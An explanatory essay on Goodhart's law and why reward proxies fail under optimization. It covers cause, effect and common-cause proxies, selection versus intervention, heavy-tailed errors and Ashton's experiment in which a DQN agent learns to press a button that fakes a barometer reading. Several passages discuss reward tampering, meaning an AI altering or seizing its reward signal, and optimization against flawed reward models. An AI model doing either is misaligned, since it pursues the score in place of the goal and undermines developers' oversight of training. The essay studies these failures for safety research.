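# Which reward proxies survive optimization: causes, effects and common-cause correlates of the goal

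## What does it mean for a proxy to be a cause, an effect or a correlate of the goal?

A proxy is a quantity that people measure and try to raise because the outcome they want is hard to measure. Schools use exam marks as a proxy for learning, and employers use tests as a proxy for how well an applicant will do the job. AI developers use a number called the reward. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, a program scores what the system does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The outcome the developers want is the goal (G), and the score is the proxy (M, for measure). The two are seldom the same. Nobody has a program that computes whether an answer really helped the user, or whether software will still run well in two years, so developers reward something they can observe today, such as a user's rating or a passed test.

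*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of unsolved problems in the theory of AI agents, gives two reasons to worry about this gap. People do not fully know what they want, and optimization magnifies small differences between what they ask for and what they want. Optimization here means any search for high values of M, whether by picking the best of many existing candidates or by changing the world to produce better ones. Optimization pressure is the strength of that search. A proxy that tracks the goal closely under light pressure can lead away from it under heavy pressure. Demski and Garrabrant point out that optimizing the goal itself would avoid the problem, but a proxy is needed only when that can't be done.

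People usually choose a proxy M because it correlated with the goal G in past data. That correlation can arise because M causes G, because G causes M, or because a third factor causes both. The data may look the same in all three cases, but the proxy may behave quite differently once someone starts optimizing it.

### Goodhart's remark and Campbell's

The best-known statement of the problem comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to use the quantity of money as a guide. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had so far moved most steadily with national income in cash terms, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the property crash of 1973–74 could explain some of this, but the British economist Charles Goodhart was struck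 that the breakdown tended to be worst for the measure that a central bank had targeted.

At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart made the remark now known as Goodhart's law, that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". In *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he describes it as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He thinks it contains the core of the Lucas critique, a better-developed argument in economics that when the authorities change how they control people, people change how they behave, because they now have a reason to meet the target. Goodhart thinks his version is slightly more general because it also covers the authorities, who want to show that they have met their targets and so may adjust their own conduct or ignore manipulation when they notice it.

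In *What is Goodhart's Law?*, Steele (1999) argues that the regularities behind the law are genuine but depend heavily on the institutions in force when the data were collected. A target can change those institutions, and then even a sound relationship may stop holding. Steele therefore rejects the reading of the law as a restatement of "correlation is not causation".

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 article about the spread of auditing in British universities. Her version leaves out statistics and central banks, and it is much broader than what Goodhart had observed, which was a tendency in one field over a few years.

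Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, reached a similar conclusion, arguably before Goodhart. Campbell's law is roughly that the more people rely on a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the "more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will distort the process it was supposed to monitor. In one of his cases, a teaching experiment in Texarkana, outside contractors were paid according to the gains in pupils' test scores, and they taught the answers to items on the final test. Campbell thought such tests might well be valuable indicators of achievement where teachers aimed at general competence, but that they lost this value when the score became the aim of the teaching.

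Neither man offered a rule for predicting which measures would stay reliable. Such a rule requires some explanation of why the measure and the goal were correlated.

### Arrows and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that changing A can change B. Rain, umbrellas and wet streets make a small one:

umbrellas ← rain → wet streets

Open umbrellas and wet streets usually appear on the same days because rain causes both, although neither affects the other. Statisticians call rain a confounder, and they call the misleading association between its two effects confounding. Someone with only daily counts of umbrellas and wet streets could not tell whether rain caused both or umbrellas made the streets wet.

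We can tell causes, effects and correlates apart by intervening on a variable, which means setting it from outside and so cutting its link to its usual causes. Suppose a city hands out umbrellas on a dry morning and pays people to open them. The number of open umbrellas now depends on the payment, not the weather, and the streets stay dry. If the city hoses down the streets instead, nobody opens an umbrella. If the city could make it rain, both the streets and the number of open umbrellas would change. Demski and Garrabrant give a similar example of mistaking an effect for a cause, in which a person carries an umbrella around to make it rain.

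Unlike intervention, selection means choosing among existing cases without changing them. For example, if you search last year's diary for the days with the most umbrellas, you will find wet days.

### Three places for a proxy

A proxy can be a cause of the goal, an effect of it, or a correlate that shares a common cause with it. In a causal graph, a direct cause is called a parent, a direct effect is called a child, and two effects of the same cause are called siblings.

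| Position of M | Graph | Example | If someone sets M from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause proxy (parent) | M → G | Money as a proxy for happiness | G can change |
| Effect proxy (child) | G → M | A contaminant test as a proxy for water quality | G stays as it was |
| Common-cause proxy (sibling) | M ← X → G | A hiring test as a proxy for job performance, where X is skill | G stays as it was |

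Money has some causal influence on happiness, so a person who pursues money as a stand-in for happiness is using a cause proxy. This works for a while. Money itself never starts to reduce happiness, but extra money eventually adds little, and the person who keeps chasing it gives up free time and friendships, which also cause happiness.

When the goal is clean water and the proxy is a test result, the proxy is an effect of the goal. An inspector tests a sample for a short list of common contaminants. Clean water causes a clean result, but changing the result does not clean the water. The test misleads when the water contains something that is not on the list. It misleads much more if the people under inspection can choose the list, because they can then pick chemicals that were never likely to be there.

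In the hiring case, skill raises both the test score and the quality of later work, but the score itself has no effect on the work. The test selects good workers as long as skill is the main cause of high scores. If the questions leak, knowing them in advance also raises scores but doesn't improve the work, so the correlation between scores and work quality weakens.

The cases in the table do not quite support a rule of rewarding only causes. Money is a cause, and it still fails if pushed far enough. The water test is an effect, but a water company that can get a clean result only by cleaning the water will clean the water. The outcome therefore depends largely on the ways an optimizer can raise M and how hard each way is. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines causal failure in MIRI's *New paper* (2018) as the failure of an effect or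 common-cause proxy when people raise it "through some mechanism that does not involve" the goal. If every practical mechanism does involve the goal, optimizing an effect can be harmless.

Real proxies are also harder to place than the table makes them look. A number in a record is nearly always an effect of the thing recorded. Height helps a basketball player directly, so it seems a clear example of a cause proxy, but a scout reads a figure on a form. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, observe that the more common arrangement has this shape: one variable (true height) causes both the goal (skill) and the metric (measured height). The graph is then

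measured height ← true height → skill

and what looked like a parent is a sibling. Anyone who can change the figure on the form can raise M without touching either true height or skill. An AI system that alters the record from which its reward comes would be taking the same shortcut, which researchers call reward tampering.

Whether M is a cause or an effect of the goal can also depend on when the goal is measured. A variable today and the same variable next year are separate points in the graph, so M may be an effect of the goal's earlier value and a cause of its later value. A good mark in a spring exam is an effect of what a pupil has learnt, but it may also win the pupil a place in a better class and so affect what the pupil learns by the following spring. An optimizer can only change the goal's future value, so M has to be classified by its relation to that value.

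Some correlations have no meaningful causal explanation. For example, the number of pirates has fallen over the past two centuries while the average global temperature has risen. These trends coincide, but recruiting more pirates would not cool the planet. Anyone who searches a large table of national statistics for correlates of growth will find many similar coincidences.

### Garrabrant's four kinds of failure

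Goodhart's law covers more than mistakes about what causes what. Garrabrant's post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which the EA Forum dates to 30 December 2017, sorts the ways proxies fail into four kinds. A few months later, MIRI published definitions that illustrate all four with height and basketball.

The regressional kind comes from imperfect measurement. Suppose the measure M equals the goal G plus random noise. A case with a very high M probably has a high G, but the noise probably also pushed M up, so G will tend to fall short of M. Tall people play basketball better on average, yet the best player Garrabrant could point to was only 6 feet 3 inches (1.91 metres), and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good. This happens with any inexact measure, but it is the mildest of the failures. A coach who knows only the candidates' heights should still prefer the taller one,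 but should expect less than the trend line predicts.

The causal kind arises when someone intervenes on a proxy that does not cause the goal. For example, a person who wants to be taller notices that good basketball players are tall, and takes up basketball. (Here height is the goal and skill is the proxy, the reverse of the other three examples.) Height improves skill, but practice won't make the person taller.

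Extremal failure occurs when the proxy reaches values far outside the range in which people observed the correlation. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 metres), owed his height to a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play basketball. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The formula may be too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a relationship that bends outside the observed range. Or the formula may be right for that range but the world may work differently beyond it, as when the wind blows harder than a gauge can register.

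Adversarial failure requires other agents with their own goals. Once they know which proxy a decision-maker uses, they have a reason to raise it. For example, aspiring basketball professionals might lie about their height. Manheim and Garrabrant include Campbell's law and the "cobra effect" in this category. The cobra effect is named after a story, possibly untrue, in which the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

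Manheim and Garrabrant say that two of the four kinds of failure, regressional and extremal, occur whatever the causal structure. A proxy that causes the goal suffers from both. Height, for example, helps a basketball player, and it is the example given for each kind. Causal failure depends by definition on the proxy's causal position. Adversarial failure depends on it some of the time, because an agent may exploit a proxy by selecting cases or by intervening. Breeding cobras is an intervention. The authorities expected people to increase the number of dead snakes by hunting wild ones, and had not considered that people could also farm new ones.

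How much protection a cause proxy gives also depends on the definition of causal failure, and Garrabrant has given two. Under the one from MIRI, the error is to intervene on M when the correlation between M and G was not causal in the right direction, so a true cause proxy is safe by definition. The definition in his paper with Manheim covers any case where the regulator's own action changes the relationship between M and G, even if the regulator's causal diagram was correct. Their example is a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. Wind does drive the mills, but enough windmills in one area slow the wind, and the measurements the planner relied on no longer hold.

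Manheim and Garrabrant divide this wider class by the point at which the regulator intervenes. Setting the metric directly is the crudest case: a teacher who changes the grades in the register has made them useless as a measure of learning and has taught nobody anything. A regulator may also act on an intermediate step between the goal and the metric, which can raise the metric and leave the goal alone. Or the regulator may act on a shared cause. Take two tests whose scores correlate partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. Write the scores as

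M = X + noise and G = X + separate noise,

where X is skill at taking tests. If a teacher drills every pupil to the same high level of X, both scores may go up, which is no bad thing. What remains of the differences between pupils is then the two separate noises, and in this simple model those are unrelated. The proxy has served its purpose once and has become a poor guide to anything further. I.e., even an intervention that helps the goal can use up the correlation that made the proxy worth having.

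*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the regressional kind is not an instance of Goodhart's law, and that the four categories leave out several others, many of them easier to describe as conflicts between a principal and the agent who acts for that principal. The first objection has some force if the law concerns relationships that collapse, because the correlation in the regressional case was imperfect from the start and does not collapse. As for the second, Garrabrant claimed only that there were "at least" four mechanisms. Demski and Garrabrant leave open whether a system that seizes control of its own reward signal commits an extremal error, a causal error or a fifth kind.

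In the 2017 post, Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example of causal Goodhart, which made it look like the least pressing of the four kinds for AI. He thought that most AI systems did not act in the sort of environment where the problem would come up, and that the error was easy to avoid where they did. He also found his human examples contrived, such as eating caviar to become rich. In 2019 Demski and Garrabrant ranked the four kinds by how much optimization power it takes before each tends to appear, from least to most. Causal Goodhart came second, after regressional and before extremal and adversarial. They presented the ranking as rough and had no experiments to support it.

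## Does causal position matter if the optimizer only selects?

An optimizer that only selects from existing cases needs the proxy M to predict the goal G. A cause, an effect or a common-cause correlate of G can predict it equally well, so M's position in the causal graph makes no difference until the optimizer changes M.

### One correlation, three graphs

Let M and G both follow the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), with a correlation of 0.6 between them. All three graphs can produce this pattern. In the equations below, e, e₁ and e₂ are standard normal noise, independent of everything else on the right-hand side.

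Cause proxy: G = 0.6M + 0.8e

Effect proxy: M = 0.6G + 0.8e

Common-cause proxy: M = 0.775X + 0.632e₁ and G = 0.775X + 0.632e₂

Someone with only a record of M and G could not tell which of these had produced it, even if the record were endless.

Suppose this person keeps the 1% of cases with the highest M. The cut-off is 2.33, and the mean M of the cases above it is about 2.67. Because M and G are jointly normal, the expected G of a case is the correlation times its M, so the group's mean G is about 1.60. This calculation doesn't use the arrows, so the answer is the same for all three graphs. The group's mean G is well below its mean M, which is the regressional failure from Garrabrant's list, but it is still above the mean of 0 expected from cases chosen at random.

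Now suppose the person takes cases at random and sets M to 2.67 in every one.

| Position of M | Mean G after selecting the top 1% on M | Mean G after setting M to 2.67 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause proxy | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Effect proxy | 1.60 | 0 |
| Common-cause proxy | 1.60 | 0 |

Setting an effect or common-cause proxy M overrides the equation for M but not the one for G, so G doesn't change. When M is a cause of G, setting it changes G by the same amount as selection did. The two amounts match because, in this example, M affects G linearly and nothing else drives them both. If half of the correlation came from a hidden common cause, setting M would raise G by only 0.80, while selection would still raise it by 1.60.

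The zeros in the table hold only if the person sets M directly, and not by raising G or the shared cause X.

### Garrabrant's sampling test

In his 2017 post, Garrabrant tests whether a failure is causal by asking if it goes away when people sample worlds in which M happens to be high, instead of acting to make M high. In his example of a safe case, someone scores finished algorithms on a set of test inputs to choose the one that will do best on random inputs. Choosing an algorithm does not change how well it performs, so there is no causal failure.

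If a proxy falls short even under sampling, the cause must be something other than the direction of the causal arrows. It may be ordinary regression, as in the example above, or an extremal failure. Garrabrant gives an abstract case of extremal failure that involves no intervention. Take two correlated normal variables, but suppose that no point outside a certain large circle is possible. Someone draws many points and keeps the one with the highest M. As the number of draws grows, G at first rises along with M. Eventually the draws reach the edge of the circle, where the point with the highest possible M has a G of 0.

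Adversarial failure can also occur when the optimizer only selects, because the candidates may intervene on the proxy themselves. If an employer hires by test score after the questions have leaked, the employer is still only selecting, but some applicants have raised their scores without becoming better at the job. Selection therefore avoids causal failure only while the candidates do not respond to it.

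### Rare, large errors

With causation out of the way, the main question is how often, and how badly, the proxy overstates the goal. We can write any proxy as

M = G + error,

since the error is just the difference between the two.

If a clerk in the numerical example enters 10 for M in one of every thousand records, whatever the true value, the overall correlation falls only from 0.60 to 0.57. But a tenth of the top 1% are now clerical errors, which lowers that group's mean G from 1.60 to about 1.46. The top 0.1% consists entirely of clerical errors, so its mean G is 0 instead of about 2.02.

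The tail of a distribution describes how common such extreme values are. As a value grows, its probability falls very fast in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, and slowly in a heavy-tailed one. Under a power law, for example, which is heavy-tailed, an error twice as large is rarer only by a fixed factor, however large the errors already are.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved two results about selecting every case with M above a cut-off, both for errors that are independent of the goal. If the error is light-tailed (lighter than any exponential curve) and the goal has no upper limit, the mean G of the selected cases grows without limit as the cut-off rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, mean G eventually falls back to the population average. The paper calls this catastrophic, though it is no worse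 than choosing at random. The results differ because a very high M can come from a fairly high G plus a fairly large error, or from one gigantic error. The first is much more likely when errors are normal, and the second is more likely when they are heavy-tailed.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out what happens on the way to the limit. They gave the goal a range from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and varied the error:

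- With exponential errors, a borderline case, G rises with M up to a point and then stays level. Further selection is useless but does no harm.
- With power-law errors, G rises, then drops sharply and ends at the level it would have had with no selection at all.

The drop occurs because, under a power law, the larger an error has to be to clear the cut-off, the further it tends to overshoot. A case with a low G needs a larger error to be selected, so it tends to have a higher M than a selected case with a high G. M and G therefore become negatively correlated among the selected cases.

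Even a very high correlation between M and G is by itself a poor guide to how hard one can select. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the heavy-tailed results to derive a rough limit on how selective one can safely be. If the correlation is ρ, one should keep at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of cases. Even with a correlation of 0.99, that means keeping at least the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995. Under their corresponding formula for normal errors, a correlation of 0.99 keeps M informative until one selects about one case in fifty billion. The limit also depends on how G is distributed. If G follows a power law too, M stays informative under much stronger selection, and if G has the heavier tail, M never stops being informative, because its highest values then come from high values of G.

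The causal graph does matter indirectly. If M is an effect of G, the noise that separates them is part of M, so selecting for high M also selects for that noise. If M is a cause of G, with G = 0.6M plus noise that is independent of M, selecting on M cannot favour the noise, and mean G stays at 0.6 times mean M however heavy the noise's tail is. This holds only if the relationship stays linear at high values of M and people record M correctly. If a clerk enters 10 for a true value of 1, selection favours the error.

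### Errors that depend on the goal

These theorems assume that errors are independent of the goal, but real errors are not. A grader misjudges good and bad essays differently, for example, and the most overrated essays may be hollow ones written to impress. Kwa and colleagues accept that independence seems to fail in practice, and they show that it is hard to replace with a milder assumption. In their counterexample, G is standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 when G lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy M is therefore right on average at every level of G, and exactly right for the best and worst cases. But under strict selection nearly all the winners come from the middle band, because only there can an error raise M far above G, so mean G stays within the band. If the same errors had applied at every level of G, mean G would have grown without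 limit. Removing the errors from the best cases made selection worse, because those cases no longer had large positive errors to raise their scores.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that dependence can do more damage than this. They constructed a case in which mean G falls without limit as selection tightens, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of G. An error tail that gets thicker as G gets worse is enough to cause this.

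They also simulated a recommendation algorithm. Exposure to past recommendations gradually shifts a user's taste, and the measure M underestimates this shift. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 settings of the algorithm at random, across which M and the goal G had a correlation of 0.8. The best setting scored 56,539 on G, but the setting with the highest M scored only 986. The mistaken assumption about how strongly users' tastes shift happened to matter most for the settings with the highest M. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not consider the simulation compelling evidence about real recommenders because it is so simple.

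In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) answer the objection by dropping the independence assumption. They distinguish four outcomes as the cut-off on M rises.

| Outcome | What happens among the selected cases |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | M and G stay positively correlated, and mean G goes to its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation goes to zero, but mean G still goes to its maximum |
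| Weak | Mean G stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Mean G goes to its minimum |

These definitions depend mainly on how G changes. In 2024, El-Mhamdi and Hoang used "strong" for any case in which the correlation turns negative. Their power-law example, where G rises and then falls back to its average, was therefore strong under the 2024 definition but is weak under the 2025 one.

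Majka and El-Mhamdi first take a goal and an error that are jointly normal, with any covariance between them, provided the goal varies more than the error. If a is the variance of G, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, then for a high cut-off m

mean G ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

The worked example from the start of this section fits the formula with a = 1, b = 0.8 and c = −0.4, which gives the slope of 0.6 again. In the top 1%, the correlation between M and G is only 0.23, so M has become a poor guide to which of the selected cases has the highest G. The case is still benign, though, because stricter selection raises mean G from 1.60 in the top 1% to about 2.38 in the top one in ten thousand.

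Their other case is strong. The goal, G, follows an exponential distribution with a minimum of 0, and they construct a power-law error that tends to be large when G is small. As the cut-off rises, mean G shrinks towards 0. Oddly, it shrinks faster when the error's tail is lighter, because a very large error then requires an even smaller G.

This only partly answers the objection. Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that dependence does not change the outcome when both tails are light, but they prove this only for jointly normal variables, and the proxy in Kwa and colleagues' counterexample fails even though the tails are light there too. That counterexample is the strong case, but it is a single construction in which Kwa and colleagues tied large errors to low values of G from the outset. It shows that proxies can fail this way under pure selection, but not how many do.

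Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of two real proxies, both openly available reward models trained on human judgements to score other models' outputs. The larger model's scores looked roughly normal on text written by a chatbot, but were harder to classify on 30,000 strings of random tokens. A light-tailed score makes a light-tailed error likely but does not guarantee it. Other researchers had already found that heavy optimization against small reward models lowers the true quality of the outputs, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the damage comes from dependence between error and quality rather than from heavy tails.

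### The dog and the barometer

Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example of causal failure in 2017. Ashton (2020), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, built one, in which an agent can either select on a common-cause proxy or intervene on it. The agent is a dog in Scotland that wants to go for a walk. It can see a barometer, but usually not the air pressure itself:

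button → barometer ← pressure → weather on the walk

High pressure produces a high barometer reading and sunshine, each nine times out of ten. Low pressure produces a low reading and rain equally reliably. At each step the dog can wait, press a button that makes the next reading high, or leave with or without a coat. A walk in the sun without a coat earns 8 points, and a walk in the rain with a coat earns 4. The wrong clothing loses 8 points, and each wait or button press loses 1. Ashton therefore rewarded the goal itself, and the barometer was a proxy that the dog might learn to rely on.

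In the main experiment, the pressure at each step is high or low with equal probability, independently of earlier steps. A dog that waits for a high reading and then leaves without a coat is selecting. It gets sun 82% of the time, so its walk is worth 5.12 points on average. A dog that presses the button is intervening. It also sees a high reading, but it gets sun only half the time, so its walk is worth 0 points on average, and it loses a point for the press. It would have done better by putting on its coat and leaving at the low reading, which is worth 1.84 points on average.

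Ashton trained two standard learning algorithms with their default settings, each ten times with the pressure visible and ten times with it hidden. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates how much reward each action will bring in each situation, and learns from stored experience. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) learns only from experience gathered under its current policy. When the agents could see the pressure, neither algorithm learned to press the button. When the pressure was hidden, A2C learned in all ten runs to wait for a high reading, and its mean reward was 4.15. DQN learned in all ten runs to press the button whenever the reading was low and then go out without a coat, and its mean reward was 2.05.

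He repeated the experiment with pressure that tended to persist from one step to the next, so the current weather was also a clue. In every run, A2C again found the best strategy (mean reward 3.58) and DQN again learned to press the button (mean reward 0.87).

Ashton hypothesizes that the result arose because DQN's stored experience did not include the previous action. Genuine high readings, which usually led to a sunny walk, went into the same memory as readings the dog had produced with the button, and the rewards for the genuine ones raised DQN's value estimates for both. He also suggests that because DQN is an off-policy method, which can learn about one policy from experience gathered under another, it may have credited policies that used the button with rewards earned without it. The two algorithms differ in several ways, and he did not vary these one at a time.

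The test was very small even for 2020, using networks of two layers of 64 neurons each and an environment designed to confuse them. The agent had no way to know whether it had just pressed the button. An agent with a memory might well have avoided the mistake, as Ashton suggests in proposing a recurrent network for a follow-up. The experiment shows that a standard algorithm can treat a correlate as a cause even when its reward is exactly what the designer wants, but not how often larger systems do this. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi argue more generally that a learner that ignores the causal structure behind its data can end up pursuing a proxy that has diverged from the goal. They describe ordinary confounding, a structure they call "mirror confounding", and a cascading structure.

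### Why training is more than selection

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) applies the results on tails directly to AI training. It treats all the models that a training process might produce as a pool, and stronger optimization as keeping only the models with a high M. Nobody can write down the full goal for a general-purpose AI system, so nobody can measure the tail of the error in advance, and the error can grow in any of the many respects that the proxy leaves out. The paper concludes that the strong case is a plausible default and that developers need a limit on optimization. Not knowing the tail is a good reason for caution, but it is weaker evidence that the worst outcome is the normal one. When heavy-tailed errors are independent of the goal, G only returns to its average. G sinks below that only if the large errors are concentrated where G is low.

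Treating training as selection also leaves out much of what training does. Selection can return only what the pool already contains. If the scores of a model's answers follow a standard normal distribution, the best of a thousand answers will score about 3.2 on average, and a score of 6 or higher will occur about once in a billion answers. Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the best of n answers from a fixed model, therefore stays fairly close to what the model already does. Reinforcement learning, however, changes the policy that produces the answers, so it can make a one-in-a-billion answer routine.

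Training can also change why the scores are high. In the worked example, the effect proxy is M = 0.6G + 0.8e, and the top 1% of cases have a mean M of 2.67, of which about 0.96 comes from G and 1.71 from e. Selection can't change that split, which depends on how much G and e vary in the pool. Suppose G is the accuracy of an answer and e is a confident tone, which raters like whether or not the answer is right. If tone is easier to change than accuracy, training may raise M to 2.67 through tone alone and leave G at 0, just as setting M from outside would.

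In some set-ups the difference between selection and training is a matter of degree. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the proofs by Kwa and colleagues, the best policy under such a penalty gives the same answers as the original model but gives high-scoring ones more often, which amounts to a soft form of selection. As developers weaken the penalty, answers that the original model almost never gave begin to dominate. The correlation between M and G in ordinary answers is then poor evidence about the new policy's answers.

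An agent's policy consists of actions that change the world, so a developer who only picks the best of several finished policies is still choosing among interventions. If someone trained a hundred of Ashton's dogs and kept the ones whose barometers read high most often, they would end up with the dogs that press the button.

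## When does rewarding a cause of the goal work, and when does it fail?

Training changes the behaviour it scores, so raising a proxy M must also raise the goal G, and it is not enough for M to predict G. A cause of G is the natural choice of proxy because raising it can raise G directly. This provably works in some settings, but in others raising a genuine cause of G lowers G overall.

### Why causes keep working

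A crop's yield depends on water, soil, sunlight and luck. Watering more doesn't change how plants turn water into growth, so what the farmer knew about water and growth still applies. The number of full sacks in the barn is only an effect of the yield, so a farmer who fills sacks with straw gets no more grain.

Statisticians call this property of causes invariance. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) states that, given the values of all the direct causes of an outcome, the probability of each outcome stays the same when someone intervenes on those causes or on any other variable except the outcome itself. A model built on effects has no such guarantee. *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning* (2019) notes that a model that predicts from symptoms assumes nobody will ever intervene on the symptoms.

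The guarantee covers only a complete set of direct causes, and rewards rarely include all of them. Suppose a pupil's learning is

G = 0.5A + 0.5B + noise,

where A is study time and B is sleep. Pupils from calm homes get more of both, so in past records B averages 0.8A. Someone who compares G with A alone will find that each extra unit of A goes with 0.9 more G. But if a school pays pupils to study longer and their sleep stays the same, each unit adds only 0.5. If they take the extra hours out of their sleep, it adds less still.

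Rewarding an indirect cause can also fail. A training budget may improve workers' skill by paying for hours of practice. If a new rule sets a fixed number of hours, a bigger budget no longer improves skill, even though practice is still just as effective.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, found that models using only causes of an outcome did not hold up better when conditions changed, as the dependability of causes would lead us to expect. For each task, they trained some models on only the features that influence the outcome and others on all available features, then tested them in a new domain. The models using all features were more accurate in every case, in both the old domain and the new one, and they lost no more accuracy in the move. Machine-learning methods designed to exploit causal structure did no better than ordinary models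 trained on the causal features.

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that several of the supposed causes had changed their relationship to the outcome between domains, which broke the assumptions behind invariance, while some non-causal features had stayed stable. If so, the mathematics is still correct, but it is hard to find a set of causes in ordinary data that meets its assumptions. The comparison also involved natural differences between domains. Causes should have their biggest advantage when someone is pushing up the features to get a better score, and nobody was doing that here.

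### When people respond to the score

Research on strategic classification studies that situation, in which a bank, a university or an employer publishes a rule and people change their features to get a favourable decision. *Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) compares rules that use causes of the outcome with rules that use correlates. If a bank looks only at causes, applicants' responses change how many people have each feature value, but not the chance of repayment at that value. For example, if income is the cause and 90% of people who earn £40,000 repay, then 90% of those who raise their income to £40,000 will repay as well. If the bank looks at a correlate, the chance of repayment at each value changes too, because people who change the correlate keep their old chance of repaying.

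This result requires the observed causes to be independent of the unobserved ones. If people on low incomes also tend to have less family support, those who raise their income to £40,000 will repay less often than those who already had that income.

Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger result in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*. In their model, a rejected applicant will spend up to some budget on changing features if that is enough to win approval. They show that there is a classifier that uses only causal features and makes no errors once applicants have responded, as long as their budget is above a finite threshold.

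One of their examples shows how this works. Each applicant has a causal feature c, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and half of them also have a hidden advantage that the bank cannot see. An applicant repays if

c + 0.5U ≥ 0,

where U is 1 for people with the advantage and 0 for everyone else. Anyone with c of at least 0 will repay, and anyone below −0.5 will default. In between, it depends on U.

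The bank approves everyone with c of at least 0. If nobody could change c, this rule would turn away people in the middle band who would have repaid. But if everyone can change c by up to 0.5, the whole middle band will move up to 0, where they all repay, with or without the hidden advantage. Those who started below −0.5 can't reach 0, and the bank is right to reject them. If people could change c by more than 0.5, some of those below −0.5 would also move up and repay.

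At a budget of 0.5, the share of applicants who would repay a loan rises from 62.5% to 75%. A quarter of all applicants make the move, but half of them would have repaid anyway, so their effort gets them approved without improving the outcome.

With smaller budgets, some good borrowers remain below the cut-off. At a budget of 0.4, for example, the bank wrongly rejects 2.5% of applicants. The causal rule is still the best linear rule down to a budget of one third. Just below that, the best rule suddenly switches to one that also uses a correlate of U, because about a third of the people in the ambiguous band can no longer move out of it, and the correlate helps the bank tell them apart.

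The theorem depends on several assumptions.

| Assumption | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The causal features and the hidden factor fully determine the outcome | Luck, such as a borrower losing a job after getting the loan |
| A limited improvement in the causal features is enough to guarantee a good outcome | A hidden problem, such as a gambling habit, that no income could offset |
| Moving the causal features in one particular direction never makes the outcome worse, for anyone | Causes that help up to a point and then do harm, or that help some people and harm others |
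| The outcome score changes smoothly with the causal features | Sudden jumps, such as losing a benefit on crossing an income limit |
| The cost of a change is a norm, such as the straight-line distance moved, and is the same for everyone | Fixed fees, and people who cannot change the feature at an affordable price |

The model also assumes that the reported value of c is accurate. The theorem does not cover an applicant who forges a payslip, because the forgery changes only the record of a cause, and that record is an effect of the cause.

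Góis and colleagues have a weaker result for outcomes that involve luck. If the bank trains its classifier on data from before applicants respond, there is a limit on how badly a causal classifier can do once they respond, but no limit for one that also uses correlates. In their simulations, the causal classifier did much better when correlates were easy to change and slightly worse when causes were easier to change. The simulations used artificial outcomes, though some included real data on income and age, so they illustrate the theory but do not test whether real borrowers fit it.

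The theorem is also about accuracy, which is a narrower aim than raising G. In the example with a budget of 0.5, a quarter of applicants still can't repay a loan, but the bank's error is zero because it correctly rejects them. The bank also has to know where the ambiguous band ends. If it set the cut-off at −0.2, people would move up only that far, and those without the hidden advantage would default.

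### When more of a cause stops helping

Invariance means that the same equation keeps holding as M rises, but the equation need not be a straight line. Water helps crops grow, but too much rots the roots. The mechanism is the same in a flooded field, but the farmer has reached a part of the curve that past harvests did not cover. This is the extremal failure from Garrabrant's list.

Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, calls this kind of mistake a functional error, where the direction of causation is right but the assumed shape of the relationship is wrong. Even the sign can be wrong, as when doctors advised parents to keep small children away from allergens. Exposure does affect allergies, but avoiding it turned out to make them more likely, because the immune system needs exposure to learn which foods are safe.

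Saturation, where the curve flattens out, does no harm by itself. Suppose

G = 1 − e^(−M).

The first unit of M adds 0.63 to G and the fifth adds only 0.01. G never falls as M rises, so pushing M further only wastes effort.

The trouble starts when that effort has a cost. If each unit of M uses up 0.1 of something else that G depends on, then

G = 1 − e^(−M) − 0.1M.

G now peaks at about 0.67, when M is 2.3. It falls back to its starting value of 0 by M = 10, and to −1 by M = 20. Someone whose records stopped at M = 2 would have seen G only rise.

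The extra term represents a second causal path from M to G, which works against the first. In medicine, a path like this can make a treatment harm patients even though the treatment improves a cause of their health. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. The earlier example of money and happiness has the same structure.

### The nail factory

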